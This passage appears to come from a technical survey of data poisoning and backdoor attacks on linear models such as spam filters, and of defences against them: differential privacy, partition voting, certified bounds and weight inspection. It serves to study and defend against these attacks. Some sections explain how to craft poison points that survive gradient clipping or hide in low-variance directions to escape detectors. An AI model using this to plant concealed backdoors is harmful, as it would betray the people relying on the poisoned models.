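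Ma and colleagues study two standard ways of making a linear model private. With output perturbation, the defender trains the model as usual and then adds noise to the weights. With objective perturbation, the defender adds a term b·w to the training objective, where b is a random vector. Along an unused direction u, the part of the objective that depends on the weight a is then ½a² + (b·u)·a, which is smallest when a = −b·u. Both methods give the model a random weight along u that is equally likely to be positive or negative.

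A long enough patch along u will therefore flip a prediction about half the time without any poison. This makes p about 50%, and at ε = 1 the guarantee only keeps the success rate with poison below 82%.

The actual success rate can be far lower than the limit. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, give the amount of noise that output perturbation adds to a ridge regression if no example is longer than 1 and all labels lie between −0.5 and 0.5. In each direction its standard deviation is

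2C · √(2·ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise is 9.7·C. A poison point that obeys the same limits on length and label shifts the weight in an unused direction by less than 0.5·C, so the noise is more than 19 times as large as the shift. The poison raises the probability that the weight has the sign the attacker wants from 50% to no more than 52%.

The poison is then almost useless, but the attacker may not need it. The noise is the same for every email the filter processes, so a patch that works once will keep working. A spammer could send test emails with one made-up word after another. About half the words that never occur in the training data would have a negative weight, and enough of them together would get spam through. To prevent this, the defender has to drop features that no trusted example uses, or limit how far an input can go in those directions.

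Two papers from 2026 look for guarantees specific to backdoors. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) starts from differential privacy, and *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) starts from f-divergences, which measure how far apart two probability distributions are.

### A poison point designed to survive clipping

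The usual private method for training models in gradient steps is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). At each step, it computes a gradient for each example in a random batch and clips, or shortens, any gradient longer than a set limit. It then averages the gradients and adds noise proportional to the limit.

Clipping defeats many poisoning attacks that depend on a few very large gradients. Jagielski and colleagues designed a poison point that does not need a large gradient to measure how much one example can influence a private model in practice, since the mathematical guarantee gives only an upper limit.

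Each example's gradient is a multiple of its features, so an observer can recognise the poison's contribution if the honest examples vary little in the poison's direction. The researchers therefore use singular value decomposition to find the direction in which the honest data vary least. They place the poison along that direction, make it about as long as an ordinary example, and give it the label that is least likely under the model. Five years later, Peinemann and colleagues used nearly the same point in their first experiments, but for a different purpose.

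To measure the influence, the researchers trained 500 models with the poison and 500 without it. They then tried to tell the two groups apart by comparing each model's output for the poison with its output for an input of zeros, using a cut-off chosen on a separate batch of 1,000 models. The test's success rate gives a lower bound on the true ε with 99% confidence. With 500 models in each group, this bound can be at most 4.54.

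The table shows the results for small neural networks that told T-shirts from trousers, with a clipping limit of 1:

| ε guaranteed by the mathematics | ε confirmed, same starting weights every time | ε confirmed, random starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 1.85 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 2.16 | 0.27 |
| No guarantee (clipping without noise) | 4.54 | 0.42 |

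For each entry, the researchers tried one, two, four and eight copies of the poison, divided each result by the number of copies, and reported the best. Only a single copy can reach 4.54 after that division, so one example was enough to tell the two groups apart perfectly when training used clipping without noise. A standard image backdoor, a white square in the corner of a picture, never got above 0.11 on this task, even without noise.

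The middle column is the closer match for a linear model, which usually starts with all its weights at zero. These networks had no regularisation, so training leaves a random starting weight almost unchanged in a direction that the honest data hardly use. The leftover weight acts as extra noise, which helps to hide the poison.

The confirmed values are several times lower than the guaranteed ones. If the true ε were 0.75 instead of 4, the poison could raise a success rate of 5% to no more than 11%. But a low value may only mean that nobody has found the best attack. *A General Framework for Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2022) tested a different poison, based on adversarial perturbation, and found it about as effective as this one. Jagielski and colleagues also proved that, for ridge regression with output perturbation, their poison confirms a value within a constant factor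 of the guaranteed ε, which limits how much a better attack could improve on it.

When Ma and colleagues attacked private logistic and ridge regressions directly, they also found that every attack achieved less than the theoretical limit allowed. In one experiment, the attacker wanted a ridge model with ε = 1 to give a poor red wine a high rating. Changing 100 of the 1,598 wines in the training set moved the prediction substantially. In a simpler task with 317 examples, changing 10 had little effect. They did not test an attack with a single point.

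Differential privacy limits a poison point's effect on the model, which also makes the point harder to detect from the weights alone. The guarantee covers any conclusion drawn from the finished model, including whether a particular poison point was in the training data. Suppose an inspector knows the suspected point, and a poisoned and a clean model are equally likely. With δ = 0, the inspector can be right at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time, which is 73% for ε = 1.

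### Letting separately trained models vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed a defence that needs no noise. The defender:

1. computes a number from each training example, such as the sum of an image's pixel values;
2. uses that number to assign the example to one of k parts;
3. trains a separate model on each part;
4. gives each new input to all k models and returns the answer with the most votes.

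Each example is assigned to a part based only on the example itself, so adding a poison point changes one part and leaves the others as they were. The point can completely change the model trained on that part, but this affects only one vote.

Suppose a team divides its emails into 11 parts and trains one filter on each. The spammer's poisoned email, which contains the words "florbit" and "quenzle", lands in part 4. When the spammer later adds both words to a spam email, filter 4 lets it through. The other ten filters give both words a weight of zero, so the words don't affect their results. If nine of them classify the email as spam and one makes an ordinary mistake, the vote is 9 to 2 and the email goes to the spam folder.

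The defender can read off from the vote whether a single poison point could have decided the result. Changing one vote reduces the winner's lead by two. A vote of 7 to 4 is safe, because one changed vote makes it 6 to 5. A vote of 6 to 5 is not safe, because one changed vote reverses it. With two classes and an odd number of filters, the winner needs a lead of at least three:

| Number of filters | Votes needed to be safe from one poison point | Training emails per filter, for a set of 2,300 |
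|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 767 |
| 5 | 4 | 460 |
| 11 | 7 | 209 |
| 51 | 27 | 45 |

In general, a lead of L votes is safe against L/2 added points, rounded down, with a small correction for the tie-breaking rule. Altering an existing example counts as two changes because it may move the example to a different part and affect two models.

This guarantee is exact, and unlike Steinhardt and colleagues' limit on average loss, it applies to each prediction separately.

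The argument fails if the poisoned point can affect the other models indirectly. For example, if the defender rescales every feature by its average and spread over the whole data set, one extreme point will change the inputs to all the models. Levine and Feizi found this flaw in borrowed training code and fixed it by computing the scaling separately for each part. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) gives the general condition that the part an item belongs to must not depend on the value of any other item an attacker might have altered. This condition also covers data such as networks of linked items.

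### When the patch moves the clean models too

Voting among models trained on different subsets of the data limits how much a poisoned point can change the prediction through training, but a backdoor attacker also adds a patch to the input. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the protection these methods give against backdoors assumes the patch would not work on models trained without poison.

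That assumption is safe if the honest data never use the patch's direction, as with the made-up words, but less safe if they vary a little along it. They did vary in Peinemann and colleagues' first experiments on Spambase, where the patch sometimes worked on clean models.

In an unfavourable case, each clean filter independently has a 50% chance of having a weight with the sign the attacker wants, and the patch is long enough to decide every vote. With 11 filters and no poison, the attacker wins the vote 50% of the time. With a poison point, the attacker has one certain vote and needs at least five of the other ten, which happens 62% of the time. With 101 filters, the poison raises the attacker's chance of winning to only 54%. Voting, like differential privacy, limits how much the poison helps the attacker, but the patch may work half the time even without poison.

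The weights of the clean models may also agree. If spam really contains less of something than ordinary mail, all the filters will learn this, and adding enough of it to spam will get the spam past them all. This is evasion, and a defence that only limits the effect of poison can't stop it. A defender can check for this by testing a suspected patch on all the models. If most of them change their answers, the cause can't be one training example.

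### Predicting a number instead of a class

For regression, the defender can take the median of the models' outputs instead of a vote. Suppose five models predict prices of 98, 101, 102, 104 and 110, so the median is 102. If a poison point makes any one of them output an arbitrary number, the median stays between 101 and 104.

*Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (2022) connects this to voting. The median is above a given price exactly when most models predict more than that price. Each threshold price therefore amounts to a vote between two classes, and the same counting applies.

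This is a strong defence against the regression attack of Peinemann and colleagues, in which the attacker chooses the exact output. In an unused direction, the clean models ignore the patch, and the attacker can only move the prediction as far as the next value on either side. The defence gives more protection when the clean models agree more closely. If their predictions are 60, 90, 102, 130 and 170, the attacker can choose any prediction from 90 to 130.

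### How newer work has changed the vote

Splitting the data into more parts means an attacker has to corrupt more models, but it also makes each model less accurate. Later researchers have tried to get more protection from fewer parts.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example to train several models instead of one. A poison point can then affect several votes, but each model has more data, and the defender knows which models share which examples.

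*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) drops the pessimistic assumption that a single poisoned point can make the model trained on it give any answer. Instead, it calculates how many labels an attacker would have to change to change each model's vote. The calculation is for very wide neural networks and covers only attacks that change labels. The paper found that when the individual models are robust, an ensemble with few parts can give stronger guarantees than one with very many. In some cases, splitting the data at all failed to reveal the underlying model's robustness.

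For a linear model and one added point, this suggests combining the vote with limits on the features. If every email's feature vector has a limited length, a poisoned email can shift the outputs of the filter trained on it by only a limited amount, so some of that filter's votes are safe too.

Voting can also help where the guarantee no longer applies. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested an ensemble of 20 language models against an attack that manipulated 10% of the human preference data used to train them, so every part of the data probably contained some poison. For a model with a billion parameters and an attack built around the name "Trump", the success rate fell from 36% for a single model to 1.5% for the ensemble. When the output was sampled more randomly, it fell from 47% to 1.9%. These results are for language models and one attack,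 so they don't show how well a linear ensemble would do.

### Limits that apply to every defence

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) proposed a limit on how much poisoning any learning method can withstand. If the best method needs m clean examples to predict the label of a given input reliably, then no method trained on n examples can withstand more than roughly n/m poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. Their attacker knows how the clean data are distributed and can remove examples as well as add them.

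Suppose two possible worlds call for different answers but produce the same data except in 1% of examples. A learner needs about 100 examples to find out which world it is in. An attacker who changes 1% of the training set can make data from one world look exactly like data from the other, so no learner can tell them apart. If the informative examples are rarer, the learner needs more data and the attacker has to change fewer examples.

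Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for three simplified tasks, including one in which each class forms a round cloud of points with a bell-curve distribution. In another, every possible input has its own unrelated label, so the learner can only memorise. If there are 2,300 inputs, it takes on the order of 2,300 examples to learn the label of any particular one. A training set of that size typically contains that input about once, so changing one or two examples is enough to make the learner's answer for it unreliable.

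The limit therefore matters for a single poison point when the right answer depends on one or two honest examples. It leaves plenty of room for more ordinary inputs. An unregularised linear model needs at least about d examples to determine d weights, so for Spambase n/m is at most about 2,300/57, or 40. This is the inverse of d/n, which also determines whether leverage can expose a poison point, so a single poison point is easier both to detect and to outweigh when honest examples far outnumber features.

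If the conjecture is true, partition voting is close to the best possible defence. The defender can make n/m parts of m examples each, just enough for each model to be accurate, and the attacker must then corrupt a fixed share of the parts. Improving the defence then requires a model that learns from less data. Wang and colleagues altered the training images in extra ways so that each model learned more from its part. This doubled the number of poison points that the vote could withstand on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on a set of German traffic signs, without reducing accuracy.

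The conjecture concerns attacks on one particular input. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that the conjecture may exaggerate the danger of attacks on overall accuracy, because the poison needed for one input may have no effect on another. This limitation does not apply to a backdoor, because the patch shifts every input in the same direction, so one imprint can affect them all.

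### Linear classifiers with and without a margin

In *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021) studied an attacker who knows the training set and can add only correctly labelled examples to it. The attacker wants the model to misclassify one particular input without altering it. The researchers assumed that some linear classifier labels every input correctly, and asked how many clean examples a learner needs before only a small share of inputs are open to attack.

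If the attacker can add unlimited examples, whether a defense can succeed depends on whether there is a margin, an empty gap between the two classes. Without a margin, no method succeeds in two or more dimensions, however much data it has. The proof places the honest examples on a circle on the surface of a ball, all labeled "positive". The attacker fills a second circle of the same size, which touches the first at the target input, with examples labeled "negative". Two equally plausible linear classifiers fit all of these examples but disagree about the target, so the learner can do no better than guess.

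When a margin separates the classes, the task becomes possible, but the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. One method that works divides the space into balls too small to contain both classes and gives each new input the label of any training example in the same ball. Correctly labelled poison can't mislead this method, but in high dimensions it would need an enormous number of examples to fill the balls.

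A single correctly labelled point can make a support vector machine (SVM) misclassify a target. The SVM is the standard linear classifier that puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of both classes. Blum and colleagues construct a case in which the positive examples are rare and spread over half of a sphere. In high dimensions, nearly all of them are almost at right angles to the target. The attacker adds one negative example just across the true boundary from the target, closer to the target than any positive example is. The SVM then classifies the target as negative.

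In this worst case, the SVM needs at least e^(d/128)/(768·α) training examples, where d is the number of features, to keep the share of vulnerable inputs below α. For α = 1% and the 2,048 features of an image network, that is about 1.2 million examples. For the 57 features of Spambase, the formula gives less than one example, so the bound is not a concern there. The result shows that such data can exist, but real data may require far fewer examples.

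If the number of poison points is limited, voting reduces the growth in the data needed from exponential to roughly linear in the number of dimensions. To protect against one point, Blum and colleagues divide the data at random into 11 blocks, train a classifier on each, and take a majority vote. The vote is wrong only if at least six classifiers are wrong. At most one of them trained on the poison point, so at least five must be clean. If each clean classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, five or more of them are wrong together on at most about 2.2% of inputs.

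The counting in this argument doesn't depend on the poison's label, so it also covers a mislabelled point. But the 2.2% refers to ordinary inputs, and an attacker who adds a patch can look for inputs that the clean classifiers misclassify far more often.

### What the protection costs in accuracy

With differential privacy, the cost depends mostly on the amount of data. Suppose that a spam filter has 57 features, that every email has a feature vector of length 1, that the emails spread evenly over all directions, and that a linear model could reproduce the labels of 0.5 and −0.5 exactly. The defender trains a ridge model and adds noise to the weights for ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, using the formula above:

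| Training emails | C | Typical size of the output | Standard deviation of the noise in it | Predictions that the noise flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 1 | 0.49 | 9.7 | 48% |
| 2,300 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.097 | 7% |
| 23,000 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.097 | Fewer than 0.01% |

At C = 1, the setting Peinemann and colleagues used in their experiments, the private filter is hardly better than chance. Lowering C strengthens regularisation, which reduces the noise faster than it reduces the output. With 2,300 emails, this brings the error rate down to about 2% at best. With ten times as much data, the noise barely reduces accuracy. Real emails are less tidy than these, and other private methods may add less noise.

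Jagielski and colleagues trained networks on 6,000 images to tell T-shirts from trousers. All the networks reached 96% to 98% training accuracy, whether ε was 1 or there was no noise. This is an easy task, so the example is optimistic.

The accuracy lost by voting depends on how well a model can learn from a fraction of the data. When Levine and Feizi trained whole neural networks on CIFAR-10, a vote among 50 networks classified 70% of test images correctly, and at least half of the images would still be classified correctly whichever nine training examples were added or removed. With 250 networks, accuracy dropped to 56%.

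Linear classifiers did much better. In a second version of the method, the researchers first trained a network on all 50,000 images without their labels, froze it, and then trained linear classifiers on its features:

| Parts | Labelled images per part | Accuracy of a single classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Changed labels that at least half of test images withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
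| 250 | 200 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |

Using 1,000 parts instead of 50 lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. Earlier in 2020, Rosenfeld and colleagues had used a formula to calculate what linear classifiers would predict on average if their training labels were flipped at random, so they didn't have to train on any flipped labels. Their guarantee held with 175 labels changed on the same images.

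These guarantees cover only changed labels, because every image, including any poisoned one, helped to train the shared network. If the network came from a source that the attacker could not influence, an added image would affect only the classifier trained on its part of the data, and the guarantees would cover added images too. The defender would then have to trust the network's supplier.

Defending against one poison point takes fewer than 50 parts. A team with 2,300 emails and 57 features could split the emails into five parts of 460, which leaves eight emails per feature, train a filter on each part, and accept a result only if at least four of the five filters agree. Emails on which the filters split three to two would need another check, such as a person reading them.

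## What the weights reveal, and to whom

Only the people who train a model can limit what one example does to it. A customer who downloads a finished spam filter has to judge it from its weights and whatever else they have. The cryptographic hiding method described earlier needs random features, which a plain linear model doesn't have, so the customer has a better chance here. How good a chance depends on what they hold:

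| What the inspector holds besides the weights | What a poison in an unused direction leaves for them to find | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Weights that look like any others | Honest data could have produced the same weights |
| A clean reference set | A component that no reference example has | Rare honest features leave one too |
| The model from before the poison arrived | The difference between the two models | Other examples that arrived in the meantime |
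| Every other training example | The exact direction of the missing example | Few inspectors have this much data |
| The patch | An output where a clean model gives zero | Getting hold of the patch |

### The weights alone

Honest data can produce any weight vector. With the squared loss and C = 1, ridge regression gives exactly the desired weights when the training set has one example per feature, with that feature set to 1, the others set to 0, and a label equal to twice the desired weight. In the toy spam filter, a new company called Florbit Quenzle could send a legitimate email containing only its name. If a user labels it "not spam", the filter ends up with the same weights as the poisoned one.

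Researchers call a closely related property forgeability. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) defines two data sets as forgeable for a given model if training on either could feasibly produce the same weights, up to a small error per step. The idea comes from machine unlearning, which tries to remove an example's effect from a trained model. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) proves that if the error is zero, the two data sets lead to the same set of possible models. In that case, nobody can tell from the weights which of the two the developer used.

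*The Measure of Deception* (2025) objects that the substitute data needed for a forgery would very rarely occur in practice, so an auditor who saw the training batches could expose the forgery with statistical tests. A data set with one feature per example would also look strange to anyone who knows what emails are like. But both arguments rely on knowledge of honest data, which an inspector with only the weights doesn't have.

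Searching for a patch cannot replace that knowledge, because a long enough patch along w flips predictions in every linear model. Some detectors for neural networks therefore look only for unusually small patches. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) describes one called K-Arm, which searches for the smallest patch it can find and raises an alarm if that patch is smaller than a threshold.

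In a linear model, the shortest vector that changes the output by 1 has length 1/|w|, so this test only measures the length of the weight vector. For the toy filter at C = 1, the shortest vector has length 1.20 before the poisoning and 1.04 after it. For a clean filter trained at C = 100, it has length 0.71. Any threshold that flags the poisoned filter would also flag this clean one.

Inspecting individual weights exposes the poison only if the attacker concentrates the imprint in a few of them. A poison of length 10 in an unused direction leaves a ridge imprint of 0.099 at C = 1. If the attacker spreads it evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, each weight changes by about 0.0018. If the clean weight vector has length 1, its weights are typically about ten times as large. If the attacker instead uses a single unused pixel, the whole 0.099 falls on a weight that would otherwise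 be zero, and an inspector who knows that clean images never use that pixel would notice it.

### Weights and a clean reference set

Trained weights are a sum of multiples of the training examples. A clean model's weights therefore lie in the span of the honest examples, which is the set of all such sums. If a poison point lies partly outside this span, it moves the weights outside too.

An inspector with a clean reference set can look for the imprint of a poisoned point x_p by projecting the weights onto the span of the reference examples and subtracting that projection from the weights. If the reference examples span the same space as the clean training data, the remainder is proportional to the component of x_p outside that space. When the poison lies in a direction absent from the clean data, this remainder is the full imprint, which is also a multiple of the patch.

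In the toy filter, an inspector with the three honest emails gets a remainder of zero on "prize", "meeting" and "invoice" and −0.33 on each of "florbit" and "quenzle". The inspector now knows the patch without having seen the poison email. This wouldn't work for a model that started from random weights and trained without regularisation, because the remainder would also include some of those starting weights.

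A reference set that is too small leaves honest weights in the remainder. If the inspector has only emails 1 and 2, the remainder is 0.19 on "prize", −0.19 on "invoice" and −0.33 on each made-up word. The first two numbers come from honest training, but the inspector cannot tell that from the arithmetic.

The number of examples needed depends on the type of data. If honest examples are measurements that vary freely within k dimensions, about k of them normally span those dimensions, so about 57 could be enough for data with 57 features. Text with rare words requires many more, because a word that occurs in one honest email in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from 1,000 reference emails and a 5% chance of being absent from 3,000. With tens of thousands of rare words, some will almost always be missing, and the projection will flag them along with the poison.

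### When honest data use the direction

If honest data vary along the poison's direction, the inspector also has to allow for how they share in setting the weights. Let w be the clean model's weights and w′ the poisoned model's. Combining the earlier equations for the change in the weights and the change in the prediction gives

w′ − w = A⁻¹x_p · (y_p − w·x_p) / (1 + s)

The change in the weights usually does not point along x_p, because multiplying by A⁻¹ shrinks x_p much more in directions where honest data vary widely than in directions where they vary little. An inspector who has both models can undo this by multiplying the difference between their weights by A.

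*Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Bertran, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula in a privacy attack. A company deletes one person's data at their request and retrains its model without it. An attacker who has the weights from before and after takes the difference and multiplies it by an estimate of A made from public data of the same kind. For ridge regressions that predicted income from US census data, the attack recovered the deleted person's record almost perfectly. It also recovered recognisable images from classifiers trained on CIFAR-10.

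A defender could do the same with two versions of a spam filter, one from before the poison email arrived and one from after. But if a thousand emails arrived between the versions, the difference would mix the effects of all of them.

The defender would also have to keep the regularisation term I/C in the estimate of A. Bertran and colleagues left it out, which did little harm on ordinary records. But omitting it would erase the evidence of a poison in an unused direction, because the public examples are all zero in that direction and so is the product.

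Without the earlier model, the inspector has to work out what the clean weights would have been. A reference set can show what is typical, but clean weights also vary from one honest training set to another. Suppose that honest labels scatter around the model's predictions with a standard deviation of 0.7, and that the clean weight along the poison's direction averages zero. For ridge regression with C = 1 and a poison label of 1, the numbers are:

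| Sum of squared honest values along the direction | Standard deviation of the clean weight | Largest average weight one poison can leave |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

In the second row, the poison can leave a weight seven standard deviations from zero, which an inspector with a good reference set would notice. In the third row, the weight is 2.4 standard deviations from zero, which isn't enough to stand out, because two or three of 57 clean weights will be more than two standard deviations out by chance. From the fourth row on, the poisoned weight looks ordinary whatever length the attacker chooses.

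The fourth row matches the direction of least variance in Spambase. The published poison of length 10 would give a ridge model a weight of only 0.098 in that direction, well inside the normal range. More reference examples can't help, because the variation comes from the training set, which the inspector doesn't have.

### Weights and every other training example

Suppose a company has kept all its training emails except the poisoned one, which the spammer got deleted from the archive. In *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) studied a privacy attacker in the same position, who knows the final weights, the training method and every example but one. They proved that for linear, ridge and logistic regression with an intercept (a constant feature that equals 1 in every example), this attacker can recover the missing example exactly, including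 its label.

For ridge regression, the proof is a subtraction. At the end of training, the pulls of all the examples add up to the weights:

w′ = C·Σ(y − w′·x)·x + C·(y_p − w′·x_p)·x_p

The sum runs over the honest examples, so the inspector can calculate everything except the last term. Subtracting the sum from the weights gives that term, a vector g that is a multiple of x_p. Since the constant feature of x_p is 1, the intercept entry of g is C times the poison's residual. Dividing g by that entry gives x_p. Dividing the entry by C gives the residual, and adding the model's prediction for x_p to the residual gives the poison's label.

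In the toy filter, the pulls of the three honest emails add up to the weights on the honest words and contribute nothing to the weights on the two made-up words, "florbit" and "quenzle". The vector g is therefore −0.33 on each made-up word and zero elsewhere, so the missing email must have contained the two made-up words equally often and no other words.

The toy filter has no intercept, so g doesn't determine the email's length and label. Balle and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the label when a linear regression has no intercept. In this ridge model, a known label of −1 still leaves two candidates with the same imprint, a longer one with each made-up word once and a shorter one with each word half a time. Word counts must be whole numbers, so the longer one is correct. An inspector who only wants the patch needs just the direction.

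Balle and colleagues point out that the recovery works whether or not the model overfits. It also doesn't require the missing example to be unusual, so it avoids having to tell a poisoned weight from an ordinary one.

The theorem does not cover the hinge loss. When training ends, some honest examples usually lie exactly on the margin, where their pull on the weights can have any strength from zero to full. The inspector can't determine that strength from the weights, and so can't always subtract the honest examples' pull. This problem doesn't arise in an unused direction, where the honest examples have no pull.

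Balle and colleagues attacked neural networks by training a second network to reconstruct the missing image from the first network's weights. The attack worked on small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 when the attacker knew the random starting weights, but failed without them. For a ridge model, the starting weights don't matter. Balle and colleagues also found that differentially private training blocked their attack on neural networks even when ε was much too large to hide whether an example was in the training set.

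An inspector who has all the clean training data can train a clean model for comparison. Berta and colleagues propose this for a consumer protection authority that orders a model from a provider, supplies the data and specifies the training method. The authority trains fewer than 30 models, some clean and some poisoned, and uses them to set a limit on how far a clean model should be from other clean models. It needs several because training a neural network gives a different result each time. The researchers tested this on image classifiers with many poisoned examples. For ridge regression, one retrained model is enough, and any difference beyond numerical error means the provider used other data or another method.

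### Weights and the patch

Sometimes an inspector finds the patch first, for example in a log of incoming emails. If the patch lies in an unused direction, they can check the model with one query, without seeing its weights. A clean toy filter outputs zero for the email "florbit quenzle", while the poisoned filter outputs −0.67.

One query is also informative when honest data use the direction a little. In the Spambase calculation above, the output for the published poison has a standard deviation of 3.5 across clean ridge models. In 95% of poisoned models it falls between about 0.85 and 1.11, because the poison's own label almost entirely determines it. Only about 3% of clean models give an output in that range. The weight looked normal among all the others, but it is strong evidence of poisoning to an inspector who knows the direction and the poison's length.

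Knowing a candidate example isn't always this useful. Bertran and colleagues also tested membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell from one model whether a candidate record was in its training data. A leading method, using 64 comparison models, did little better than guessing on linear models of census data. A likely reason is that one ordinary record among thousands has very low leverage and barely moves the weights, whereas a poison point has to move them.

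### Why a reliable backdoor is detectable in principle

A short argument connects the attack's success to how well an inspector can detect it. Trained models vary because developers collect different honest examples and training may involve randomness. Training with the poison therefore produces one distribution of models, and training without it produces another. Their statistical distance (also called total variation distance) is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of models.

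The models on which the attack succeeds are one such set. So if a patch succeeds with probability p without the poison and q with it,

q − p ≤ statistical distance

When poisoned and clean models are equally likely, the best possible inspector is right with probability ½ + ½·(statistical distance). This probability is at least ½ + ½·(q − p), by the inequality.

An inspector who has the patch can test a model by adding the patch to an input and calling the model poisoned if the attack succeeds. If the attack succeeds on a share q of poisoned models and a share p of clean ones, the inspector is right about a share q of the poisoned models and a share 1 − p of the clean ones. With the success rates from the first experiments of Peinemann and colleagues, the inspector would be right 91% of the time on Spambase and 99.99% on Phishing.

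The guarantee is weaker if the patch already works on many clean models. If it works on half of them, the inspector may be right only 75% of the time. Differential privacy limits the statistical distance directly. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, that distance can't exceed 0.46, which gives the 73% limit mentioned earlier on an inspector's accuracy.

An attacker can't plant a backdoor that relies on the poison and also make the poisoned models statistically indistinguishable from clean ones. But an inspector needs the patch to run the simple test.

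Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, proved that no detector works in every case without such knowledge. If an example can take infinitely many values, for any detector there is some combination of honest data and backdoor against which it does no better than guessing. This holds even if the detector is given the training data and the exact distribution of honest examples, so no number of clean reference examples can remove the limit.

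The theorem assumes that poisoned examples can overlap slightly with honest ones. If they never overlap, the obstacle disappears. This happens when the poison lies in an unused direction, because no honest example has the same value along that direction.

Pichler and colleagues illustrate the attacker's advantage with 150 examples in two dimensions. Their detector projects every example onto one fixed line and checks whether the results have the expected distribution. An attacker who knows the line shifts about half the examples and reverses their labels without changing the distribution along it. The detector finds nothing (p = 0.24), but the poisoning changes the classifier's boundary. An inspector who checks the weights in only a few directions has the same weakness.

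The impossibility result covers the worst case across all possible kinds of honest data and backdoors. It doesn't show that one poison point in a ridge model can escape a detector designed to find it. The researchers conclude that designers should state which attacks or data their detector is for.

### How many poisoned examples make the patch visible

When many poisoned examples share a patch, the patch's direction can become visible in the weights. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (Granziol and Flynn, 2025) uses random matrix theory, the study of large tables of random numbers, to work out when the weights align with the patch.

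In their model, the features are independent bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 1, and half the labels are +1 and half are −1. The attacker takes a fraction θ of the examples, adds the same vector of length α to each and changes their labels to +1. Without regularisation, the average output for a new patched input is

α²θ / (1 + α²θ)

(Granziol and Flynn print twice this value. It would approach 2 for a very strong patch, although all the poisoned labels are 1, and a direct calculation gives the formula above.)

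Applied to a data set the size of Spambase, with 2,300 examples, 57 features and α = 3, their model gives roughly these results:

| Poisoned examples | Weight along the patch | Typical random weight in other directions | Patched inputs classified as +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 230 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 98% |
| 23 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 70% |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 51% |

The patch is clearly visible in the weights with 230 poisoned examples, but with only one it is invisible and has almost no effect. The theory applies less well to the last row, because it assumes that the poisoned fraction stays fixed as the data set grows.

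A single example could match the average output of the 230 if α were about 45, close to the 48 standard deviations that a leverage of 0.5 requires. The weight along the patch would be about 0.01, half the size of the random weights around it. The attack would rely on a very long patch rather than a large weight, so the method that finds a widely shared patch would miss it.

Granziol and Flynn also propose a diagnostic based on the input Hessian, a matrix that describes how the loss curves as the input changes. For a linear regression with one output, this matrix is a multiple of wwᵀ, so it adds no information about a backdoor beyond the weights. The diagnostic is more useful for models with several outputs. The researchers added a small cross to 10% of the MNIST images of digits other than zero and labelled them as zeros. The cross was clearly visible in the matrix's leading direction, though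 accuracy on clean images fell only from 88.2% to 87.8%.

In a repeat of this experiment on CIFAR-10 with a deep network, the diagnostic failed well before the attack did as the poisoned fraction shrank. In one setting, the attack still succeeded 77% of the time with 0.1% of the data poisoned.

### Measuring how large a reference set must be

An experiment could show when a clean reference set is enough. Researchers would draw many separate samples of honest data, add one poison point to half of them, and train a linear model on each. The poison would lie along an added feature that varies slightly across honest examples, and the researchers would increase that variation in steps. They would keep only poison points that meet a set success rate with a patch of limited length.

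The inspector would receive one model's weights and m clean examples, then decide whether the model was poisoned and name the most likely patch. The researchers would increase m from ten to several times the size of the training set. They would count false alarms on clean models as well as missed poison, since Pichler and colleagues found that evaluations of almost all published defences omit false alarms. Data with many rare words would need a separate run.

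If the calculations above are right, the inspector should make almost no errors when the poison lies in an unused direction, once the reference set covers the span of the honest data. When honest examples vary more along the poison's direction, the error rate should level off above zero however large m becomes. A defender could use the amount of variation at which this starts to decide whether to collect more clean examples or ask the developer for the training data.

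## What training gradients and influence scores reveal

The final weights of a linear model are the sum of all the updates made in training. A team that trains its own model can also log each example's gradient at every step, or calculate an influence score for each example, which estimates how the model would change without it. Both methods can miss a single poison point among thousands if the defender examines the wrong training step or uses the wrong formula, though both seem well suited to finding one.

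### A gradient is a scaled copy of its example

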